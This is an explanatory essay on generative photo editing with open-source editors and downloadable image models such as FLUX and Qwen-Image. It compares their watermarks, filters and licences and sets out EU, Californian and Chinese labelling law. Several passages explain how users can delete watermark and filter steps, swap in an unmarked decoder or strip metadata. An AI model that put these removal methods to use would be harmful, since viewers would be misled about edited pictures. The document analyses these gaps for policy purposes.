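Apple can remove an app from its store and Adobe can close a customer's account, but neither step stops people from using free software on their own computers. A user can erase a bystander from a street photograph without opening an account or sending the photo to anyone. No company checks the request, and the file contains a record of the edit only if the software adds one and the user doesn't remove it.

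### Four pieces of software

A generative edit made with what people often call "open-source AI" usually takes four pieces of software from different developers. The editor is a free program such as GIMP or Krita, whose source code anyone can read and change. GIMP 3.0, released in March 2025, has no generative model of its own. A plug-in such as Krita AI Diffusion adds a generative command. The plug-in can pass the selected area to a workflow program such as ComfyUI, where users link the steps of loading a model, reading the request, applying the mask, generating the pixels and saving the result. The workflow program then runs an open-weight model.

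| Piece | Example | Who controls it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | GIMP, Krita | The project's developers | What the exported file contains |
| Plug-in | Krita AI Diffusion | Its own developers, usually not the editor's | Which generative commands the user sees |
| Workflow program | ComfyUI | Comfy Org, which maintains it | Which steps are available and which run by default |
| Open-weight model | FLUX, Qwen-Image | Black Forest Labs, Alibaba | Training, licence and example code |

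With open-source editors and downloadable models, several groups share the decisions that Adobe mostly makes for Photoshop, and none of them sees the whole edit. Krita's export code can't record that a model drew part of the picture unless the plug-in passes that information on. Black Forest Labs never handles the finished file, so "model provider", the term Partnership on AI (2024) uses, fits it better than "vendor". The plug-in's developers come closest to being a vendor, because they put the generative command in front of the user.

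"Open source" is also a loose description of many of the models. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, hasn't approved the licence for FLUX.2 dev, a large downloadable model. That definition doesn't allow a licence to restrict what people use the software for, so a model whose licence bans deceptive pictures isn't open source in the strict sense.

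These models no longer need expensive hardware. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a downloadable model, released in October, that runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. It can generate a one-megapixel picture through ComfyUI in under nine seconds on an RTX 4070, a popular gaming card. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September, also edits pictures on consumer cards. Users can circle the area to change, paint over it or supply a separate mask, according to *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* (杨, 2026).

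### The same model as a service and as a download

Black Forest Labs offers FLUX both as a hosted service, which runs on the company's servers, and as downloads. The safeguards differ considerably.

| | Hosted FLUX service | FLUX.2 download |
|---|---|---|
| Signed C2PA record | On every final image | None from Black Forest Labs |
| Invisible watermark | Optional | Optional; example in the code |
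| Filters | On requests, uploaded pictures and results | Supplied with the code |
| Can the user switch them off? | Developers can adjust some filters, such as the one for gore; the company describes no way to refuse the record | Yes |

According to Black Forest Labs' *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, the hosted service's record includes the model, the time and a statement that generative AI created the picture. It omits the request and anything that identifies the user. The help page lists a "created" action but none for edits. If that list is complete, a real photo with one bystander removed gets the same description as a street the model invented, which is the mistake that annoyed photographers on Instagram.

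Black Forest Labs does not sign images made with its downloaded models or lend out its certificate, and it leaves any legal duty to mark the images to whoever runs the model. *FLUX.2*, its published code for running those models, includes an optional invisible watermark and recommends adding C2PA or similar metadata. But ComfyUI runs the weights with its own code, so the company's watermark and filters are missing unless someone adds them.

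By default, ComfyUI stores the entire workflow, including the prompt and the model's name, in each PNG file it saves. Users can turn this off with a start-up option. The workflow gives a reader more information than Adobe's record, which omits the prompt. But it is unsigned, and its purpose is to let artists reload their settings. If a plug-in adds the result to Krita as a new layer, the exported picture contains the workflow only if the plug-in and Krita both copy it. GIMP lets users remove metadata when they export a file.

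The hosted version of FLUX 3 Image Klein also restores the original pixels outside the edited area. People who run the downloaded model have to add a similar step themselves or accept that it may slightly redraw the other passers-by.

### Why marks need the user's cooperation

The watermark in the FLUX.2 code is a separate step that runs after the model has finished. In outline, the program does this:

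1. picture = model(photo, request)
2. marked = watermark(picture)
3. save(marked)

A user who edits the code to save the picture without marking it gets an unmarked file of the same quality. Users can remove filters in the same way, since these are also separate steps around the model. A hosted service runs much the same steps, but on a computer that the user can't reach.

C2PA's command-line tool and libraries are open source, and Black Forest Labs points developers to them. But anyone can copy a key stored in an open-source program and sign false records with it. An open-source project could instead keep the key on a server and have the program send the server the manifest without the photo. That would protect the user's privacy, but the server could not verify what the program reported. Someone could add smoke to the building and modify the program to report a crop instead.

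The server would be safer if it signed only one statement, that generative AI had changed the picture. Few people would want to make that claim falsely, except to discredit a genuine photo. The project would still have to pay for the server and obtain a trusted certificate, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

Adding an IPTC metadata field requires no signing key, so a plug-in could have the editor write "Edited using Generative AI" into the file by default and let the user delete it. Plug-in developers should do at least this much, because it would inform viewers about many honest edits with almost no effort, though it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to deceive.

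### Marks and refusals trained into the model

A developer can train the watermark into the model instead of adding it in a separate step, so that users can't remove it by deleting a line of code. This usually means further training the decoder, which produces the final pixels, until every picture contains a pattern that a matching detector recognises. Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published such a method, Stable Signature, in 2023. The next year, researchers at Duke University reported that further training of the decoder could remove the mark while keeping the pictures' quality.

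A user may not need to retrain the model to remove a trained-in mark. The decoder is a separate part of the model, and Black Forest Labs publishes FLUX.2's decoder as its own download. If a compatible decoder without the mark exists, a user can swap it in. One skilled person can also publish an unmarked version for everyone else. The mark would still stay on the pictures of people who never look for a replacement.

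The mark has the same weakness as SynthID in small edits. If the program restores the original pixels around the erased bystander, the mark survives only in a small patch of pavement. It is also identical in every copy of the model, so it can be used to identify the model that made an edit but not the person who used it.

Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.2's watermark only as part of the code around the model, but it has used training to stop the model undressing people. According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company removes nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, then trains the model further to suppress certain concepts. It hired the testing firm Cinder to try about 3,800 prompts on FLUX.2 and rival open-weight models. Some prompts were requests to undress a clothed person in an uploaded photo or to make someone look younger. Human reviewers judged the results.

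The company's five models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models. The extra training cut failures by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions. These are large improvements, but the company presents the failure rates relative to the worst model tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0. If a rival failed on half the prompts, a tenfold improvement would leave a failure rate of 5 per cent. Someone with a downloaded model can keep trying unobserved. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

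Cinder's tests also didn't measure what happens when someone retrains the model, for instance with a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches a model new content. Black Forest Labs expects its training to make its model harder to retrain this way than others, which is plausible but untested. None of these tests concerned deception, and a model that refuses to undress the bystander will still erase her or add smoke to the building.

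### What the licences require

The licences vary even within one company's range.

| Model | Licence | Filters | Telling viewers about AI | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein, 4B version | Apache 2.0 | Encouraged | Not required | A list of banned uses that doesn't change the licence |
| FLUX.2 klein, 9B version, and FLUX.2 dev | FLUX Non-Commercial License | Filters or a review of results required | Required where the law requires it | Unlawful, fraudulent and abusive uses banned |
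| Qwen-Image-Edit | Apache 2.0 | Not required | Not required | No ban in the licence |

Black Forest Labs released the smaller model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the software, partly because of the model's results in the safety tests. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the description that accompanies the model, rules out deceptive content, harassment and non-consensual intimate imagery, but adds that nothing in the description restricts the licence, so the list amounts to a request.

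Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* is much stricter. It makes users solely responsible for their pictures, forbids them from bypassing protections, and ends automatically if they break it. The company may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or review. NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes the same arrangement for the downloadable version of the earlier Kontext editing model.

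Alibaba has moved towards a stricter licence. Qwen, its model team, released the first Qwen-Image-Edit and a later version, 2511, under Apache 2.0. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* reports that the company replaced that licence for Qwen-Image-2.1. Gen-ai.news (2026) describes the replacement as a research licence, with a separate one for commercial use. A limit on commercial use does little against deception, because someone who posts a false picture of the street usually earns nothing from it.

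Black Forest Labs has the clearest ban on deception. Its *Usage Policy*, revised in August 2026, forbids content that falsely represents events in a way "likely to deceive a reasonable viewer" without appropriate disclosure. Unlike Adobe's rule, this one applies even without real-world harm, so it would cover the empty street posted as evidence of a curfew. The policy also bans removing C2PA records and watermarks. Someone who never turns on the optional watermark probably doesn't break that rule, because there is no mark to remove.

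The company is unlikely to discover a breach on a private computer. Its policy is written to cover anyone who uses a FLUX model, but it may not bind everyone. A person who downloaded the 4B version under Apache 2.0 could reasonably argue that the licence does not require them to follow it.

### The case for open tools

Supporters of open tools value privacy, and the 2024 protest against Adobe's terms shows why. With these tools, a lawyer can edit photographs of an injured client on an office computer without any company's software or moderators reviewing the drafts. Black Forest Labs makes a similar argument to businesses that have to keep their data on their own systems.

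Open models also allow research that a hosted service can prevent. The company argues that sharing models speeds up discovery and supports competition and security. The research on watermarks supports part of this claim. For example, the experiments on watermarks that cover part of a picture used a downloadable model whose inner workings the researchers could examine.

Users of open tools also don't depend on one company's rules or product plans. A downloaded model keeps working after its maker retires it, unlike the Google model that Adobe had to schedule for removal. Artists can choose their own filters, which matters to anyone who has had a harmless request refused, such as one for a werewolf or a Mac mini.

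Open software is compatible with provenance records. It also helps viewers, because C2PA's free tools let them check a signed record without depending on Google or Apple.

a16z's *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, an interview with Adam Chen and Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, presents the company as proof that openness and responsibility can coexist. The venture capital firm led the company's seed round, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion. The test results support it for sexual images, at least until someone retrains the model, but they don't address deception.

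### No recall and little monitoring

When reviewers showed that Google's Reimagine could add corpses to photographs, Google could change the tool for everyone at once. Black Forest Labs can't do this with its downloadable models, and it acknowledges that if someone finds a weakness after release, "it is not possible to fully withdraw all copies".

Two of Black Forest Labs' models would remain available if the company deleted its own copies, because other people have also published them. Beenga's *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B* is an exact copy that a developer keeps in case the original becomes restricted or disappears. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* is an unmodified copy of a model that Black Forest Labs lets people download only after they accept conditions. Unsloth published it so that people could skip that step, though the licence still applies. Both copies have legitimate uses.

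The company looks for patterns of abuse, asks websites to take down services that misuse its models, and can ban users of its hosted service. These measures can work against a public nudify website, but not against someone who edits the street photograph on a home computer.

The objection that published weights can't be recalled is correct, and it is a good reason to test a model much more thoroughly before publishing its weights than before adding it to a hosted service. The objection that developers can't monitor how downloaded models are used is weaker. Hosting a model makes monitoring and enforcement possible, but companies don't always act on what they can see, as the Grok case showed.

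### Commercial apps built on open-weight models

Many people use an open-weight model through a company's product instead of downloading it, so a vendor is again involved. In April 2025, for example, the image-editing company Invoke offered FLUX dev to its commercial subscribers through its own hosted service, under a licence from Black Forest Labs (Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms*). Other products use FLUX models that can't be downloaded, such as the Pro version of Kontext, which Photoshop adopted.

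Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, revised in August 2026, sets out what a European company owes when it builds an app on FLUX dev. It has to:

- filter unlawful content or review results before anyone distributes them;
- follow the law on provenance marks;
- report usage data, such as the number of images;
- delete the model if Black Forest Labs tells it to;
- defend Black Forest Labs against claims over what its users make.

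These terms restore some of the control that Black Forest Labs gives up by offering a model for public download. An identifiable business with a subscription has more reason to delete a model than an anonymous user. But a count of images doesn't show what is in them, so Black Forest Labs still depends on the app's maker to notice abuse.

It is fair to hold the app's maker responsible for the pictures, since it chooses the commands, sets the filters and controls the file the user saves. It also has fewer excuses than the developer of Uncensored AI, which relied on xAI's hosted model, because a company that runs the model itself can test it with the same undressing prompts before release and can't blame a supplier for changing the settings. It can also sign every edit with a key kept on its own server.

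Responsibility is less clear when the product runs on the customer's own device. Black Forest Labs announced that new ASUS ProArt laptops would come with a version of FLUX.2 klein for that hardware. The companies behind such a laptop can choose its default filters and marks, but they won't see the pictures, and a skilled owner can install something else. They should be responsible for the defaults, which most owners will probably leave alone, but not for what the program does after the owner replaces or rewrites it.

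Larger customers can also retrain models themselves. In December 2026, Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* offered companies licences to do this with their own pictures and run the models on their own computers. Retraining can weaken the original developer's safeguards, even if nobody intends it, so a company that retrains a model should repeat the safety tests on its own version.

Black Forest Labs' EU terms let it require commercial customers to use reasonable filters and provenance controls that it supplies or endorses. It could use this clause to make every customer's app record generative edits by default, including in countries where the law doesn't require it.

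## What the law requires of vendors

Until recently, vendors could decide whether to mark generative edits. China has required marks since September 2025, and the European Union and California since 2 August 2026. Their laws differ on which edits need a mark, who must add it, and what social networks must do with it.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate pictures, sound, video or text. They must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made or AI-altered. The marking method must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost.

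The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain these four words. A method is effective if people can use it to recognise AI content, and reliable if the detector gives correct answers under normal conditions. It is robust if it still works after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if it works across companies' systems. A mark without a detector doesn't meet the duty.

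The duty concerns how a picture was made. The Commission tells providers not to process information about the creator to meet it, and doesn't require them to keep the picture's full history. A vendor could therefore comply with a mark that discloses only that AI changed the street photograph.

Viewers won't see such a mark unless they check for it. Another part of Article 50 requires visible labels on deep fakes, but only from "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use AI professionally. The Commission says that private individuals who make deep fakes and post them on social media are exempt. If the user adds smoke to the building and posts the picture from a personal account, the Act doesn't require them to label it. Social networks that only distribute the picture have no duty under Article 50 either, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. For most people's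 edited photos, the vendor's hidden mark is the only disclosure the Article guarantees.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But vendors will probably follow the guidelines until a court disagrees.

### When the model comes from another company

The EU AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether free or paid. Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) concludes that the article covers companies whose applications use other companies' models.

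Adobe is therefore the likely provider when a Photoshop user adds smoke with a Google model. Adobe may rely on a mark that Google's model has already added, but it is still responsible if that mark is missing or inadequate. This rule is sensible because Adobe controls the saved file, and because a vendor could otherwise avoid the duty by offering an outside model.

The Commission says that open-source AI systems must meet Article 50, but developers of separate open-source components, such as models and tools, are exempt if the component isn't itself an AI system. Black Forest Labs' downloadable FLUX weights would normally count as a component, but a finished editor that includes them would be a system.

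The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a plug-in may not be covered. If a private user then combines the plug-in with a downloaded model at home, perhaps nobody has a duty to mark the result.

### Where standard editing ends

Article 50(2) has two exceptions that matter for photo editors, one for AI that assists with standard editing and one for AI that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

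The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. It lists dust removal among its exempt examples, although a strict reading of that description would exclude every generative edit, since a model that removes a speck of dust also generates the pixels that replace it. So the size and effect of a change must matter more than the method. The Commission asks whether the edit changes the picture's "meaning, style or intent".

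The exceptions apply to individual edits, not to the whole program, so Photoshop can leave a small correction unmarked even though it also offers Generative Fill.

| Exempt, according to the Commission | Needs a mark |
|---|---|
| Noise reduction, sharpening, minor colour changes and minor cropping | Extreme changes to light or colour that alter the message |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people in a way that changes meaning and substance |
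| Blurring faces; deleting a background | Replacing a face or substantially changing it |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new picture shape | Composites that change how people, objects or events appear |
| Turning a black-and-white photo into colour | Changing a person's body shape or skin colour |

The Commission's draft guidelines from May exempted noise reduction and small colour changes but not object removal. The final guidelines keep those exemptions and require marking for object removal only where it changes the content's meaning and substance.

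Some of the exemptions are generous. They cover colouring an old photograph, which means inventing its colours, and deleting a background, which can remove evidence of where someone was. But the Commission says each case needs its own assessment, so the list doesn't give vendors complete protection.

### The street photograph under the EU test

The vendor clearly has to mark an edit that adds smoke to the building, because it inserts something that wasn't there and suggests an event that didn't happen. The user's private purpose, such as amusing friends, doesn't affect the provider's duty. The Commission gives the similar example of a deep fake on a family Christmas card, which the provider still has to mark.

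Widening the frame is probably exempt if the user only wants the photo to fit a different shape. This would cover the photographer whose picture Instagram labelled after it was extended from 2:3 to 4:5. But the model may fill the new area with something that wasn't in the scene. The potted plant that Apple's tool added to one photo hardly matters, but a police car added at the edge of a street would matter. The vendor can't tell from the command alone which kind of addition the model has made.

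Removing a bystander from a photo is the hardest case. The edit is arguably exempt if the photo goes in a holiday album, but not if it is posted as proof that nobody broke a curfew. Photoshop has to record the edit before the photo is put to either use.

In a similar example in its definition of deep fakes, the Commission says that removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor an edit to make a picture a deep fake, but that substantial background edits to news photographs may be enough. This distinction makes sense for a newspaper, which knows how it will use the picture, but it is much less helpful to a vendor, which doesn't know how the picture will be used.

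A careful vendor will therefore mark every generative removal, since the Act provides fines for missing marks but none for unnecessary ones. The marks can hurt photographers, though, because platforms may turn them into a broad "AI" label. In some cases, such as cleaning up the edge around someone's hair, Adobe's automatic records go further than the guidelines seem to require. Its customers are right that the law doesn't require Adobe to label everything, but the law gives Adobe little reason to be more selective.

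### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act doesn't specify which marks vendors must use. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. The Commission organised the independent experts who drafted it and published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed a day later.

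Companies that sign it promise to mark pictures in two layers:

1. signed and time-stamped metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the picture;
2. an invisible watermark in the pixels.

The drafters ask for both because no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. A company can use a different method if it can prove that the method works at least as well.

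The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) concludes that it is the only technology that fits the description of the first layer. IPTC's own unsigned field wouldn't be enough.

None of the three vendors has publicly described both a watermark and a signed record for every generative edit. Edits made with Adobe's Firefly and Google's Magic Eraser seem to lack the watermark, and Apple's smoky building example seems to lack the signed record. Adobe and Google may use other watermarks that they haven't described, and the law may exempt some of their edits.

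Signatories to the Code also promise to keep existing metadata when someone edits a picture with their AI, as far as technically feasible. If the phone signed the street photograph, the editor should keep the record of that signature when it removes the bystander. Signatories also have to forbid users to strip the metadata, as Adobe already did. For open-source systems and models, they need only recommend in the documentation that users keep it.

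The drafters encourage companies to record the type of edit, such as "object removal", but don't require it. This is a missed opportunity, because the editing program already has this information from the command the user chose. Detectors may also show how much of a picture AI changed and where, but don't have to.

### Detection tools

Signatories must give the public a free way to check for their marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators must get free access with no limit on the number of requests.

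Google has signed the Code, but its public SynthID website bars bulk queries, so to keep its promise it would have to offer newsrooms and researchers another way to make them. The Code allows rate limits as a defence against attackers, so bulk access needs some balancing against security, but a newsroom that wants to check thousands of pictures now has a clear basis for requesting that access.

When someone submits a picture to a detector, the signatory must delete it immediately after checking it and may not use it for unrelated purposes.

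By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people no longer have to try one after another. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest three ways to do it:

- a standard method for sending a query to the right company's detector;
- a readable sign in the picture that tells people which detector to use;
- one shared detector that any signatory can join.

The second option would be easiest for viewers if the sign survives sharing. But a sign that anyone can read may also be easier to find and remove, and the drafters require safeguards against such misuse.

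The Code's tests cover many of the ways records get lost. As far as technically feasible, marks have to survive compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and being photographed on a screen. The tests apply to the metadata and the watermark together, so the metadata can fail a screenshot test if the watermark passes. A small edit could fail on both, because a watermark on a small area is hard to detect. A vendor could argue that a better mark isn't feasible, but most vendors could mark the whole picture.

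### Open models and the critics

The Code encourages makers of open models to build in watermarks so that companies using the models can comply more easily. Model makers can sign it voluntarily, and Black Forest Labs has. The Code also relaxes its rule on protecting signing keys for programs that run on a user's own computer and can't keep a key secret.

The human-rights group WITNESS (2026) objected to the second draft's treatment of privacy, the integrity of a picture's chain of records, open-weight models, and public reporting. On privacy, it complained that the draft covered other marking methods but not the main one. The final Code partly answers this complaint by encouraging signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the signed metadata, but a film-maker in danger would have good reason to want a ban on including it.

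### Signatories, dates and fines

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers. The European Commission's (2026) list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, but not Adobe or Apple.

Adobe and Apple still have to obey Article 50, but they have to show by other means that their marking is adequate. The guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's point by point. They can also expect more questions from regulators. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, points out that authorities can still investigate what a signatory does.

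Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems on the EU market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Pictures made before August don't need marks added.

The deadline for Apple's new tools depends on how regulators classify them. iOS 27 came out in September 2026. If Extend and Spatial Reframing were a new AI system, Apple had to comply from the first day it offered them in the EU, but it could argue for the December date if they were an update to an older system. Apple promised its watermark only for "later this year", which would have been too late for any non-exempt edits if the tools were a new system.

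A provider that breaks the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A vendor with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. When setting a fine, authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and whether the company cooperated.

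Enforcement may be uneven within one program. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises a system when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Google Photos with a Google model would probably come under the AI Office, while Photoshop with the same model would come under a national authority.

### The ban on sexual manipulation

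Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the main provisions.

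The ban doesn't apply only to apps that advertise undressing. A company breaks it by selling a system intended for such images, but also by selling a general tool when all of these conditions hold:

1. The tool's design or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. The user doesn't need to make significant technical changes to get them.
3. The tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

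An ordinary photo editor could meet the first two conditions, since Photoshop's Generative Fill works much like some undressing apps. Whether Photoshop is lawful under this rule therefore depends on how well Adobe's screening works. Apple should check what Clean Up draws when someone circles a person's clothes, since a tool without a text box can still fill in skin.

The law sets no failure rate that counts as reliable, but the word "reproducible" suggests that regulators should test repeated attempts, not single ones. The duty to correct reported misuse means that a vendor can't test once and stop. This duty would have counted heavily against X in the Grok case.

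The wording of the ban leaves some gaps. A picture of the bystander in a bikini may not show her intimate parts, so much of the abuse on Grok could fall outside the ban. Article 5(1b) also excludes from manipulation any edit that doesn't increase the exposure of intimate parts already in the picture. The vendor of an app that puts a colleague's face on a nude body could therefore argue that the body was already exposed. A regulator could reasonably reply that the app has generated a new nude image of the colleague, but a court may have to decide.

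It is unclear what "significant" means for downloadable models. Deleting the line of code that runs a filter is trivial, and installing an add-on file that lets a model draw nudity isn't much harder. If courts treated both changes as significant, a developer could comply with safeguards that are easy to bypass. The ban applies to systems, so its effect on a company that publishes only model weights is also uncertain.

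Users break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine for the vendor with €20 billion in turnover is €1.4 billion.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. The Act covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that people in California can access and that has more than a million monthly visitors or users.

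A covered company must do three things:

- put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated pictures, video and audio;
- offer users the option of adding a visible one;
- provide a free public tool that detects whether its system created or altered a file.

The hidden disclosure must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier, as far as feasible. Adobe says its automatic record may include nearly the same information. The disclosure must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Microsoft's researchers concluded that nobody can currently meet that standard in full, so what vendors must do depends largely on what is feasible.

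Unlike the EU, California has no exception for standard editing. The duty to offer a visible label covers content that AI "created or altered". The duty to add a hidden label refers to AI-generated content that the system "created", though the label must include the time of any alteration. A vendor could argue that a real photograph with one bystander removed isn't AI-generated content, but that reading fits badly with the requirement to record alterations, and marking the file is safer.

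The Act's definition of a covered company also fits Photoshop less well than the EU's. Adobe produces Firefly, but not the Google model in the same menu. The Act partly deals with this by requiring companies that license their systems to others to include a contract term that the licensee keep the disclosure feature working. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The model maker is therefore responsible for enforcing the vendor's compliance, whereas EU law places the duty directly on the vendor.

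AB 853 extends the next duties beyond software vendors. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms, including social networks and search engines with more than two million monthly users, must check for standard provenance data and tell users when it indicates AI generation or substantial alteration. They may not knowingly remove this data where keeping it is technically feasible. This rule addresses the loss of Content Credentials on upload, which EU law leaves mostly to voluntary action.

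Sites that host downloadable AI systems also have a duty, from 1 January 2027, not to knowingly offer any that fail to place the required disclosures in their output. It isn't clear how this applies to model weights such as FLUX.2, whose watermark is an optional step in separate code.

From 1 January 2028, California will also require new cameras and phones sold in the state to attach a hidden disclosure by default to the photos they take, as far as feasible, and to let users choose whether to include it. The Pixel 10 already signs photos by default, but Apple's Reference Image wouldn't satisfy the rule as it now works, because it is opt-in.

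California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. One violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is small for Adobe or Google. The total could be much larger if a court counted each unmarked picture as its own violation.

### China's labelling rules

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Online services that generate or edit content with AI must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the type of content, the service provider's name or code, and a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

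Services must also add a visible label when they generate or significantly alter content in ways that could confuse the public. A national standard requires the label's text on a picture to be at least 5 per cent as tall as the picture's shortest side, which is 60 pixels for a street photograph of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels. Adding smoke to the building would very likely require such a label. Whether removing a bystander requires one depends on what counts as a significant change.

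A user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The service may provide it after explaining that the user is now responsible for labelling, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The exception suits a designer who needs a clean picture, but the record links that picture to an account, which would worry anyone with reason to fear the authorities.

Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If they find no label but detect signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI. This covers more pictures than checking metadata alone, but risks wrongly labelling genuine photographs. The rules also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting or forging labels.

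### The same editor under three laws

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who marks the edit | The company that offers the editor under its name | The company that produces the AI system, if it has over a million monthly users | The online service that generates or edits the picture |
| Hidden mark | Yes, except for standard editing and minor changes | Yes, for AI-generated content | Yes, in the metadata |
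| Visible label | Only from professional users, on deep fakes | Vendor has to offer it | Yes, if the change is significant and could confuse the public |
| Public detector | Yes | Yes | Not under the labelling rules |
| Social networks | Encouraged to keep marks | Must keep and show provenance data from 2027 | Must check for labels and inform viewers |

A vendor that sells worldwide would find it easiest to attach a signed record and a watermark to every generative edit, offer a visible label, and run a free detector. That would satisfy most of the marking duties in all three places. The vendor would then need a separate feature only for China, where the visible label is compulsory.

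### Who pays when a marked picture deceives

None of these rules settles who is liable when a vendor marks an edit correctly and the picture still does harm. Suppose the user adds smoke to the building and posts the photo with a false report of a fire. The vendor has recorded the edit accurately and done everything Article 50 requires, but the social network removes that record, and a shop on the ground floor loses a week's customers.

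The European Commission stresses that a mark doesn't make a picture lawful. The user could still be liable under national law for fraud or for harming the shop's reputation. The marking rules don't cover whether the shop could also sue the vendor. The Commission proposed a directive on civil liability for AI in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will help only some victims. People can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for property damage and lost data, but not for lost sales like the shop's. The bystander might have a claim if someone used an editor to make a fake nude of her and the experience made her ill, but she would have to show that the software was defective. That would be easier if it had no safeguards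 than if someone had found a way around good ones.

An editor that adds smoke on request is working as designed, which makes it hard to call defective. Holding the vendor liable for every user who passes the image off as real would also make little sense, since the vendor can't see the caption. The harder cases are those in which the vendor knew people regularly used a feature to deceive and left it unchanged. The EU's ban on sexual manipulation already judges vendors partly by how they respond to reported misuse, but no equivalent rule covers fake images of fires.

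## Whether built-in editing makes deception easier

A vendor bears more responsibility for a false picture of a fire if the user wouldn't have made it without the vendor's tool. People faked photographs long before generative models existed. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a 1937 photograph of Stalin from which a retoucher later airbrushed Nikolai Yezhov, an associate who had fallen from favour. That is the same kind of edit as erasing the bystander from the street photograph, but it took skill with an airbrush. The vendor's responsibility depends on how many deceptive edits people make only because the tool is already in front of them, which is much harder to measure than how realistic the edits look.

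### What someone needs in order to deceive

A user who wants people to believe that a building in a street photograph is on fire needs a program that can add smoke, and enough skill, time and money to use it. They also need a believable starting picture and must accept some risk that someone will trace the fake to them.

| Barrier | Embedded tool | Standalone generator | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
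| Finding a tool | Already in the photo app or in Photoshop | User has to know of one and open it | User has to find and install several pieces of software |
| Skill | A tap or a short request | A short request | Some technical knowledge to set up, then a short request |
| Time | Seconds to minutes | Much the same, plus moving the file | Perhaps an evening to set up, then seconds to minutes |
| Money | Often free with the phone; Photoshop needs a subscription | Often free for light use | Free software, but a suitable computer |
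| Believable starting picture | The user's own photo | The user's own photo, if the service accepts uploads | The user's own photo |
| Risk of being traced | Usually an account, and often a record in the file | Usually an account; marks vary by company | No account; marks only if the user keeps them |

Built-in editors and standalone generators used to differ more in the picture they started from. A generator that works only from text has to invent the street, and anyone who knows the street will notice that the shops are wrong. But many standalone generators now edit uploaded photos. For example, the sexualised pictures that people made with Grok were edits of real photographs. Apple's Image Playground also edits real photos and comes installed on the phone, so it could go in either of the first two columns.

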